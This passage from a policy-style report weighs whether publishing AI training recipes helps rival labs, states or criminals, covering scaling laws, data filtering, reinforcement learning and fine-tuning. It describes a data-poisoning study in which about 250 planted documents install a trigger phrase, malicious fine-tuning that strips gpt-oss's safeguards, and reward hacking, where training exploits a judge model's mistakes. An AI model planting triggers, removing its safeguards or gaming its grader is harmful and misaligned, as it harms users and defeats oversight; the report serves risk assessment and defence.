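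This gain grows much more slowly with scale than the transformer's, though. By Tian and colleagues' formula, a run a thousand times smaller would still get about half the gain. Publishing a good mixture-of-experts design therefore helps everyone who pretrains a model, but it helps large developers about twice as much proportionally and far more in money. A small developer also needs enough memory for all the experts, including those the model isn't using at a given moment.

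Optimisers seem to offer less. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives, many of them advertised by their inventors as twice as fast. Against a carefully tuned AdamW, the best were 1.4 times as fast for models of 0.1 billion weights and only 1.1 times as fast for 1.2 billion. On these results, better optimisers help small developers more, because the gain shrinks with scale. However, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) describes a modified optimiser that kept a lead of 20 to 30 per cent at 1.2 billion weights, and the lead grew with longer training. Either way, ordinary tuning has a larger effect. Wen and colleagues doubled the training speed of a small model just by correcting the learning rate in GPT-3's published recipe. An inexperienced team may therefore gain more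 from a list of settings that work than from a new optimiser.

Newer kinds of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates tokens to one another, barely affect measures of training efficiency. They are mainly meant to reduce the memory a model needs for long texts. Companies with millions of users save the most, but a person running a long job on one machine also benefits. That person doesn't need a paper, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets its attention design too. A developer that releases weights has to reveal the architecture, since nobody could run the model without it, but can still keep the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the scaling laws secret.

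Of these discoveries, scaling laws most clearly favour large developers. A team making one small model can try several sizes and keep the best, but a lab planning a $500 million run gets one attempt and has to choose the size, data and settings from experiments on smaller models. Tian and colleagues trained hundreds of models to obtain their formulas. A rival that reads the formulas can skip much of that work and is less likely to make an expensive mistake like following Kaplan's rule.

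Knowing that a method works at scale is also valuable. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight old chips, so a small team can test whether an idea helps a tiny model, but not whether the gain will grow, shrink or reverse in a run a million times larger. If a frontier lab announces that a method still worked in a full-sized run, rival labs learn something that is too expensive to check casually, while a criminal group can't do anything with the information.

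This pattern could change. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past discoveries may have favoured large runs because the leading labs were scaling up and looked for methods that worked well at large scale. Researchers with limited computing power might find methods that work better for small runs, and publishing those would help small developers more than most past discoveries have.

For now, terrorists and criminals gain the least from architecture and scaling discoveries because they rarely pretrain language models. A hostile state with a large computing programme gains much more. Under Tian and colleagues' formula, a state with 7 per cent of the leading lab's computing power would still get about three-quarters of the lab's gain from mixture-of-experts.

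Secrecy may not keep such discoveries for long from rival labs and states with enough computing power to use them. Forethought argues that a scale-dependent improvement becomes easier to find as training runs grow, because even a clumsy version of it then beats a well-tuned older method by a wide margin. Secrecy works best against developers too small to use the improvement.

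## What does publishing the training data mixture give away?

Patel and Han's experiments suggest that a rival lab would want to see the data mixture more than any other part of a training method, since better data saved more computation than changes to the model and its settings. The mixture also affects misuse more directly than an optimiser does, because a model learns about viruses and software flaws from its training text.

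### What a data recipe contains

Frontier developers usually describe their data in a sentence or two, so the detailed examples come from fully open projects, which release their data and code as well as their weights. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the data sources for OLMo 2, a language model from the US non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The list, most of which anyone in the field could have guessed, consists of web pages, academic papers, scientific preprints, mathematical web pages, mathematical proofs and code, Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks, and programs from the code-sharing site GitHub.

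How the developers processed these sources is harder to guess. Developers usually begin by removing duplicates, since the same text may appear on many websites. *K2-V2* (2025), a paper on another fully open model, explains that this makes repetition "a design choice, not an accident". That model's developers then repeated the best documents, judging quality partly by how many years a document had stayed on the web. Filters remove most of the remaining text. OLMo 2's web text is the tenth of a deduplicated crawl that a small classifier scored highest.

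Many developers also add synthetic data, which is text that another model wrote. K2-V2's team used a small open-weight model from Mistral to turn real documents into about 950 billion words of questions and answers.

The order of the data matters too. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the three stages of training that OLMo 2's successor went through before post-training. The table gives the figures for the version with 32 billion weights, with costs based on the reported chip time and the rent of $3 an hour used earlier.

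| Stage | Text | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens from the web, academic PDFs, code and similar sources | 977,000 | $2.9 million |
| Midtraining | Two runs of 100 billion tokens, rich in code, mathematics, questions and worked reasoning | 37,000 | $110,000 |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, including many long documents | 25,000 | $74,000 |

A criminal group with $1 million could not afford the first stage of pretraining, but it could afford the second, midtraining, because one run costs about $55,000 and can start from someone else's released base model. The midtraining mixture is therefore the part of a published pretraining recipe that a small actor could most plausibly use. But Olmo 3's mixture improves general skills such as mathematics and programming, and a group that wants those skills can download a finished model that already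 has them.

### How much is better data worth?

Olmo 3 came close to Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, after training on about a sixth as many tokens. It scored 96.2 per cent to Qwen's 95.4 on a mathematics test, but 57.5 to Qwen's 67.3 on a set of difficult science questions. The two models differ in much besides their data, so the comparison can't show how much the data contributed.

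Experiments that change only the data give a clearer answer. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) tested different training data for models that read both text and images, keeping the architecture, training settings and computation fixed. Better data raised the average score of a model with two billion weights by 7.2 percentage points across nine tests. The paper also reports that its models approached well-known ones that had used up to 150 times as much computation. This comparison is a less reliable measure of data quality because the models come from different developers.

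For language models, *ÜberWeb* (2026) shows how much the benefit of cleaning training data depends on fitting the method to the task. In models with three billion weights trained on 60 billion tokens, cleaning only the English text improved performance in other languages by 3.9 per cent over an uncurated baseline. Designing a separate cleaning process for each language improved it by 16.9 per cent.

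These gains could mean that better data helps a model learn more in the end, or only helps it learn the same things sooner. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that when a developer's training text matches the target task, selecting data only gets the model to the same final result faster, whatever the selection method. When the two differ, selection can also improve the final result. A developer can check which case applies by comparing an ordinary model's prediction error on the training text with its error on the target task.

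Acceleration matters most to developers who run out of money before their model stops improving, which includes nearly every small developer. Like a better architecture, it provides a compute-equivalent gain. Advancement depends on the target, so a frontier lab's general-purpose mixture may not help someone with an unusual aim much. The Russian freelancers who trained a drone classifier needed footage of combat in Ukraine, and no lab's recipe for web text would have helped them choose it.

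### Who gains from the description, and who from the documents?

A rival lab can do a lot with a description alone, because it already has large collections of web text and the engineers to process them. A list of proportions and filters helps it choose which of many possible combinations to try. It could discover some of this itself at modest cost. *FLUX* (2026) compared data-cleaning methods on models of 0.53 billion to 3 billion weights, using 20 tokens per weight. At the prices used earlier, the largest of these runs would cost about $3,600, so a frontier lab could easily afford hundreds of them.

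Small experiments can mislead, however. Ettinger and colleagues found that small models may score no better than chance on certain tasks, which makes it impossible to tell a good mixture from a bad one. They had to design special tests to get useful results at small scale. A rival that read a description of the mixture a frontier lab chose for a full-sized run would learn how those choices turned out, much as it would learn from an announcement that an architecture works at scale.

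Small developers gain more from the documents themselves, because collecting and cleaning trillions of tokens takes staff and equipment they lack. Olmo 3's developers released nine trillion tokens of cleaned pretraining text, the exact mixture they used, and a sample of 150 billion tokens for people with less computing power. At 20 tokens per weight, the sample is enough to train a model of about 7.5 billion weights, which would cost about $22,000. The Brown University students who copied GPT-2 had to guess at OpenAI's filters, but a similar team today could download a much larger collection that has already been filtered.

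A frontier lab's description of its mixture therefore helps a small developer only as much as that mixture improves on the best public one, and only to the extent that the developer can reproduce it. A description of licensed books or of problems written by hired experts does not supply the books or the problems. A rival lab can license similar books and hire its own experts, but a fraud ring can't. The same limit applies to the short public summaries of training data that some laws require (see "Can regulators and safety researchers be told without telling everyone?").

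Malicious actors seldom pretrain language models, so publishing either the description or the documents would change little of what they do now. The documents could matter more if they contained dangerous knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere, but some developers now remove such material.

### Leaving out dangerous material

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public study of this kind of filtering. Researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether filtering could durably keep knowledge of a dangerous subject out of an open-weight model. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in how their data was filtered and in small adjustments to keep the amount of training equal.

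The filter had two stages. The first searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, and cleared more than 90 per cent of documents with little computation. In the second, a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, identified which of the remaining documents to remove. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the word list, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents.

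For safety, the team tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous biological knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The effect of filtering lasted through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining had withstood.

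O'Brien and colleagues doubt that this amount of extra training is a firm limit, because anyone who can train for a hundred steps can usually train for thousands. They expect the shortage of suitable text to be a greater obstacle. The documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to create, even though they were fairly harmless, and dangerous material would require rarer expertise. This suggests that a malicious actor would need the removed documents from the developer and would gain little from a description of how they were removed.

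The study is limited because its models were small and had no instruction training, and its tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to make anything. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied with the question, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find that information with a search tool may not gain much from the model.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering training data works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It works less well against a general tendency, such as producing abusive text, probably because a model can pick up a tendency from many kinds of writing, whereas a precise fact appears in few documents. They are unsure how well it works against abilities closely tied to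 useful ones, such as hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

The Chinese company Moonshot provided a test of the hacking case in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about three trillion weights. During post-training, Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in the midtraining data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both before releasing the weights but kept the general programming tasks.

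Moonshot then compared the released model with a version that had kept the material, testing how well each could exploit real software flaws in a controlled environment. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the scores of two other open-weight models on this test.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with security data removed | 81.0% |
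| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with security data kept | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but undid only about a sixth of the 57-point improvement over Kimi K3. Most of the new hacking ability evidently came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

This effect is much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, for at least two possible reasons. Hacking overlaps with ordinary programming far more than knowledge of dangerous viruses overlaps with everyday text. Moonshot also filtered only the later stages of training, so the model could still have learned about security during its original pretraining. Filtering every stage would help separate the two explanations, but it would be very expensive at this scale.

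Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). A small reduction may be enough for that, since Moonshot says that closed models were already ahead. But the reduction does little to keep hacking ability from criminals, who can download a model that solves 81 per cent of the tasks, or DeepSeek's model, which solves more. A criminal who wanted the missing 9.5 points would find it easier to switch models than to recreate Moonshot's security data.

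### Does publishing a filter help someone put the material back?

Developers that filter their data have mostly kept the details private. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier companies had mentioned removing harmful content, but none had said precisely what it removed, how, how much, or how it checked the result. The lack of detail makes it harder to learn from failures. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, but they could not compare it properly with the successful studies because developers rarely report how much data they filtered or how much computation they used to do so.

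Another developer could copy a published filter's two-stage design, run it over its own data for less than 1 per cent of its training budget, and release a model that knows less about biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering took a day and a half on 80 chips, or about $8,600 at $3 per chip-hour. Developers that release weights are the most likely to benefit, because they can't correct a model after people have downloaded it. They include some of the rival labs that secrecy is supposed to hold back.

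The description is less useful to a malicious actor. Knowing that a developer used a word list and a classifier doesn't reveal what the excluded documents said. A detailed list of excluded subjects might draw attention to some of them, but public tests of dangerous knowledge already name the main ones.

Publishing a working filter is riskier than describing one, because someone could in principle use it to collect the documents it was built to remove. This risk seems small for *Deep Ignorance*, because its strict filter removed about one document in twelve, many of them harmless, and could only find documents that were already public. A more precise filter would be more useful to both developers and malicious actors, particularly if it had been trained on dangerous examples written or selected by experts.

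O'Brien and colleagues sensibly published their code, models and results but withheld the documents that the filter had removed. Evo 2's developers had likewise disclosed that they excluded viral genomes. In both cases, publishing the method without the excluded data gives developers of safer models what they need, and helps them much more than it helps anyone trying to undo the work, who would need the data.

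### Could someone plant text in the sources?

Disclosure could also help a malicious actor who never trains or downloads a model. Developers collect much of their training text from public websites that strangers can edit. Someone who knew which sites a developer used might plant text there to make its next model misbehave, an attack called data poisoning. The attacker would need neither chips nor knowledge of how to train a model, so the cost of training would not prevent the attack.

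*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how much planted text such an attack would need. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models ranging from 0.6 billion to 13 billion weights. They added corrupting documents to the training data to make the models produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be impractical for a large model.

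About 250 documents were enough at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training tokens. A hundred documents did not work reliably at any size.

Producing gibberish is only a nuisance, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it easily. They did not test whether the effect would survive the post-training that commercial models receive, and further training on clean text weakened a similar effect in their smaller experiments. They also do not know whether the same number of documents would be enough to cause more harmful behaviour or to affect much larger models.

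Anthropic considers getting text into the training data to be attackers' main difficulty. A list of sources could show them where to place that text, so it is potentially more useful to them than the finding about 250 documents. The list helps less if attackers could already guess what is on it. Many open recipes include Wikipedia, GitHub and large web crawls, and Ettinger and colleagues say that Olmo 3 draws mostly on the same types of source as other open models. An attacker could therefore suspect, without seeing a list, that a frontier developer trains on Wikipedia, and Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker might be able to alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text.

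Computer security researchers have long objected to relying on this kind of secrecy. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the objection to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew how it worked. They accept that hiding a well-defended system's design can make an attack somewhat harder, but they object to making secrecy the main defence because it creates false confidence and keeps outsiders from finding weaknesses. A developer makes this mistake if it leaves Wikipedia off its list of sources and doesn't check the text it collects.

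Secrecy is more useful for details that outsiders can't guess, such as small, unusual sources that a developer relies on heavily, the dates when it will collect text, and the exact rules its filters use to accept a page. Withholding these does little harm to other researchers and might hinder an attacker. Knowing only that a mixture is, say, half web text and a tenth code would give an attacker almost no help.

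If a developer describes its data after training has finished, an attacker can no longer change what that model was trained on, though the information may help in attacking a later model that uses the same sites. Anthropic also points out that the attacker has to plant text before the developer inspects the data and the finished model, which gives defenders an advantage. The developer can do this inspection in private, but outsiders can search the data for planted text only if the developer publishes the documents themselves, as the Olmo team does, and not just a list of sources.

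## Do reinforcement-learning and fine-tuning recipes help people with small budgets?

The objection to secrecy looks weakest for post-training. A criminal group with $100,000 has no use for a better way to pretrain a frontier model, but it can download a model somebody else pretrained and train it further. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that post-training and inference techniques "might warrant particular attention" because small teams could afford them, though RAND did not try to measure how much anyone would gain.

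### How a model learns from answers that a program can check

Fine-tuning requires good examples, but reinforcement learning requires only a way to score the model's own attempts. The best-known published recipe uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used to train R1, an open-weight reasoning model that it released in January 2025. One round of training goes like this:

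1. The developer gives the model a question whose answer a program can check.
2. The model writes a group of $G$ separate answers.
3. The program gives each answer a reward $r_i$, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The algorithm compares each answer with the rest of its group by calculating its advantage,
$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$
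5. It then adjusts the weights so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to "What is 17 × 24?" and two give the correct result, 408. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.43$, or about 1.7, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.6. The update therefore reinforces each correct answer strongly and discourages each wrong one more weakly. Later in training, when six of the eight answers are right, a correct answer has an advantage of only about 0.6 and a wrong one has an advantage of about −1.7.

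If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore need problems the model can solve some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

Two mechanisms keep the updates small. The first limits how far a round of updates can usefully change a token's probability. With a limit of 20 per cent, if a token in a good answer starts with a probability of 10 per cent, raising it above 12 per cent brings no further benefit. The second adds a penalty if the model drifts too far from a reference copy.

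GRPO appeals to people with little money mainly because it needs less memory. The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of answers to the same question. However, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often have to generate far more answers to each question.

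*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek first applied GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3, without showing it any human examples of reasoning. Training raised the model's score on the 2024 edition of a difficult American school mathematics competition from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. But the resulting model, R1-Zero, mixed languages and its answers were hard to read, so DeepSeek made R1 with a longer recipe that alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on examples.

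Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that training R1 cost the equivalent of $294,000, on top of the cost of the base model. The largest criminal groups in RAND's table could pay that sum, and DeepSeek had released the base model for free. But DeepSeek also released R1 for free, and people had downloaded it 10.9 million times by September 2025, so a group that wanted R1's general reasoning ability had no reason to repeat the training.

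### Which part of a recipe is scarce?

The algorithm is only one of four things that a developer needs for reinforcement learning.

| Part | Purpose | What developers usually publish | What a small team still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Turns scores into changes to the weights | The equations, often with code | Very little |
| Tasks and environments | Problems to attempt, and simulated computers to attempt them on | Some sets of mathematics and programming problems | Large and varied sets at the right difficulty |
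| Graders | Score each attempt | Simple checks for right answers | Reliable scores for work with no definite answer |
| Infrastructure | Generates and scores a great many attempts | Increasingly, the software | The machines, and people who can run them |

DeepSeek's own account supports this ranking. Guo and colleagues attribute R1's success to hard questions, a reliable way of checking answers and enough computing power, rather than to large-scale human annotation. Even DeepSeek lacked some of these in software engineering, where testing finished programs took so long that it did little reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint of the same work, reports no huge improvement over DeepSeek-V3 on software engineering tasks.

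Training the newest open-weight models takes far more of the scarce resources. Moonshot trained Kimi K3, released in July 2026, to carry out long tasks on simulated computers called sandboxes. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes during training and evaluation, and its software could restore a saved one in 49 milliseconds. Maier reports that Moonshot used substantially more computing power for reinforcement learning on the next version, K3.1 Pro, across hundreds of kinds of task.

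Moonshot published K3's weights and, as The Decoder reported, some of its infrastructure, including tools for running AI agents at scale. It withheld the training datasets and disclosed only how it had collected them, so Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* concludes that nobody could reproduce the whole process from the release. As with pretraining data, a rival lab could work from the description, but a small group would still have to write or buy thousands of problems and a working check for each.

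A developer that withholds a new reinforcement-learning equation is protecting the part of its training recipe that outsiders can most easily replace, because they can use an older public equation instead. Its collection of tasks and graders is harder to replace, and the developer can keep that collection private while publishing the equation.

### How quickly did others copy R1?

DeepSeek published R1's weights and a description of the method but not the full implementation. Within a week of the release, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, announced TinyZero, which reproduced the basic effect for less than $30. Pan's group trained a model with three billion weights on a puzzle in which the player combines several numbers to reach a target. The model learned to try possibilities and check its own results, but a model with half a billion weights did not.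 Pan reported that three different reinforcement-learning algorithms all worked.

In February 2025 another team based at Berkeley released DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained for about $4,500. Reinforcement learning raised its score on the same school competition from about 29 to 43 per cent. But the team started from a small model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs, so much of the reasoning ability came from DeepSeek's larger run.

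*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a May 2025 survey of such projects, reports that groups had reached performance comparable to R1's with similar training procedures and entirely public data.

These copies are good evidence that a written description of a post-training method can be enough for people with little money to reproduce it, if they know how to train models. Copying GPT-2 had taken about $50,000 of donated computing. But the R1 projects mostly reproduced skill at mathematics and programming, where public problems with known answers are plentiful. None of the cheap runs made a small model as good as R1 itself, which has 671 billion weights. At one byte per weight, just loading R1 takes nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and training it takes several times as much memory.

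### What happens in larger runs

Researchers at Meta and several universities tested what happens when the budget grows. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mostly to train a model of eight billion weights on mathematics problems. They found that its success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

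$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the success rate before training, and $R_C$ is the rate after $C$ hours of computation. $A$ is the ceiling that the method approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the number of hours at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

A method with a low $C_{\text{mid}}$ and a low $A$ can look best in a cheap test but lose in an expensive one. In this invented example, both methods start from a success rate of 20 per cent with $B = 1$. Method X has a ceiling of 50 per cent and reaches half of its gain after 1,000 chip-hours. Method Y has a ceiling of 65 per cent but takes 4,000 chip-hours to reach half of its gain. The costs assume the rent of $3 an hour used earlier, although GB200 chips cost more.

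| Chip-hours | Cost | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $3,000 | 35% | 29% |
| 5,000 | $15,000 | 45% | 45% |
| 16,000 | $48,000 | 48% | 56% |
| 100,000 | $300,000 | 50% | 63% |

Method X is the better choice for someone who can spend $3,000, so learning that Y does better in longer runs doesn't help them, though it does help anyone who can spend more than $15,000. Khatri and colleagues found differences of this kind between published recipes, and could usually detect them from the early part of a run. Their first comparisons took about 4,000 chip-hours each and their longer ones 16,000, or roughly $12,000 and $48,000 at $3 per chip-hour. Their largest run took 100,000 chip-hours.

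Reinforcement-learning discoveries can favour larger budgets, as many pretraining discoveries do, but a large budget here may be tens of thousands of dollars. A well-funded criminal group could pay for one of the longer runs. It could not easily afford the whole study, at $1.2 million or more, but publication saves it that expense.

Some of the useful details are also very small. Using a more precise number format in the model's last layer, a fix MiniMax had already published, raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent, and a reader can copy it in minutes on any budget. Many other choices that researchers had thought important, such as the order of the problems, mostly changed how fast the model reached its ceiling and hardly changed the ceiling. The final recipe combined published methods and contained no new algorithm, so its most valuable part is the list of what works together.

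A better starting model helped more than most of these details. A larger mixture-of-experts model matched the eight-billion-weight model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation, according to the account of the study in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Someone with a fixed budget could therefore gain more when a developer releases stronger weights than when it publishes a better recipe.

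Frontier developers now use much more computation for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, and a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. R1-Zero's 100,000 chip-hours were only 3.75 per cent of what DeepSeek had used to pretrain the base model. The method that small teams copied in early 2025 used unusually little computation, and leading labs now do reinforcement learning at a scale those teams cannot reach.

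### Does misuse need an automatic grader?

Defenders of openness can argue that reinforcement learning is more useful for mathematics than for crime. It works well only if a program can score the attempts accurately and cheaply. Otherwise, the developer has to use another model as the judge, and training may produce answers that exploit the judge's mistakes without being any good. Guo and colleagues call this reward hacking. They found dependable scoring hard to build even for ordinary writing, and for tasks without it they relied on human-written examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

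The argument is strong for laboratory biology. Meta's longest run took 7,400 steps, and Khatri and colleagues normally used 768 answers per step. A run of that length with that many answers per step would require about 5.7 million scored attempts. If each attempt were a real experiment, a laboratory that completed 1,000 a week would need 109 years. DeepSeek's preprint discusses hypothetical models that test their answers with biological or chemical reagents, but nobody today could run such tests nearly as fast as a program checks mathematics answers.

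Software is different, because a computer can run a program thousands of times and record whether it did what the developer wanted. In "capture the flag" security competitions, for example, contestants look for a hidden string of text in a deliberately flawed system, and a program checks the string instantly. Moonshot's training of K3.1 Pro included security tasks until the company removed them. A state hacking unit or a capable criminal group could plausibly build such tasks too, so a published recipe is more useful to them than to someone interested in biology.

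However, the argument applies only to reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning requires examples but no grader. The Russian freelancers who trained a drone classifier, for instance, had footage and labels. A person can also judge results by eye when there are only a few. For written questions about biology, an answer key serves as a grader, so someone could improve a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject even if no program can check whether its advice would work in a laboratory.

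### OpenAI's test of harmful fine-tuning

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it estimated the danger by fine-tuning the larger version, which has about 120 billion weights, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning.

The experimenters imagined an attacker with technical skill, good reinforcement-learning software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the ability to train a comparable model from scratch. In RAND's terms, this attacker falls somewhere between a major criminal group and a leading state-sponsored one. The experimenters also used OpenAI's own training system and its most effective private techniques, which neither kind of group would have. The test therefore shows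 roughly what an attacker could do with a leading lab's post-training recipe.

They compared the result with OpenAI's closed o3 model and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that biologists seldom write down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 |
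| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting of unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 |
| Professional-level hacking competitions | Worse | Not tested |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not tested |

The model's biology scores rose substantially during training, partly because the model lost its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes safeguards as much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Even with extra data aimed at its weakest skill, finding errors in protocols, the model still performed below human experts.

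Hacking scores barely changed after the researchers trained the model on 264 competition problems, and the improvement on professional problems was within the margin of error. Supplementary methods added at most four percentage points. This is the opposite of what the argument about graders would lead us to expect, since hacking problems have the better grader. Wallace and colleagues explain that most of the model's failures weren't specific to security, because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising ideas. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on such general skills before release, so a little more training on hacking problems could add little.

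That explanation helps reconcile the study with R1-Zero's large gain. DeepSeek started from a base model that had never had reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI started from a finished product. A published recipe is most useful to someone who has only a raw base model. Where developers also release well-trained versions, the recipe's remaining use is narrow training for purposes the developer did not serve, and an attacker needs suitable data for that. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice would probably have.

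OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" level of danger, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI released the original model but kept the fine-tuned weights private. It described the fine-tuning only in general terms, which it judged would help attackers too little to outweigh the benefit of openness.

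The study has several weaknesses. The researchers did not fine-tune the competing open-weight models in the same way, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those. Their datasets were small, and their hacking problems included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also suggest that further pretraining on biological documents might have achieved more than reinforcement learning did. One result is evidence against this. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's pretraining, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model pretrained without that reduction.

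METR (2025) reviewed the experiment's methods under a nondisclosure agreement. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered six of the recommendations urgent and found that OpenAI had at least partly dealt with all six. The remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the scores at which it would have called the model dangerous. METR also pointed out that the study excluded better-resourced actors. If a biology start-up retrained the model thoroughly for legitimate research and released the new weights, a malicious actor could download them without doing any training.

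No developer seems to have repeated the exercise for a newer model. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported harmful fine-tuning tests before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) argues that such tests should be a necessary step. Government evaluators have tested newer models as released. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models completed 28.5. That test doesn't measure what K3 could do after further training.

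Moonshot's comparison of K3.1 Pro with and without its security training gives a better, though still rough, idea of what specialised data and reinforcement-learning tasks add when a top developer supplies them. The gap was 9.5 percentage points, which is modest compared with what the general model can already do. In August 2025 Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might one day reach the "High" level. For hacking in particular, the abilities an attacker now gets without any fine-tuning have grown far more than fine-tuning added to gpt-oss.

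### Image models of real people

The clearest harm from cheap, published fine-tuning comes from image models adapted to depict identifiable people, not from frontier language models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, found 34,439 such models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where users share image models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022.

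Researchers looked more closely at about 2,000 models from Civitai and Hugging Face. Of the models that depicted a real person, 96 per cent depicted a woman, and the researchers found no sign that any of the people had consented. Many of the descriptions hinted at sexual use, which both sites restrict. Not all the targets were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

Adapting a model this way takes as few as 20 pictures, about 15 minutes and a consumer computer. Four-fifths of the models on Civitai were labelled as using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Researchers at Microsoft published the technique in 2021 as a cheaper way to adapt language models, but its most visible abuse has involved pictures.

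The objection doesn't account for this kind of uplift. The people who made these models could not have trained an image generator, and most would presumably not have invented the technique. They needed it because a general image model can't depict a private person who wasn't in its training data. They already had everything else they needed, since photographs of the victim are easy to find and the maker can judge the result by looking at it.

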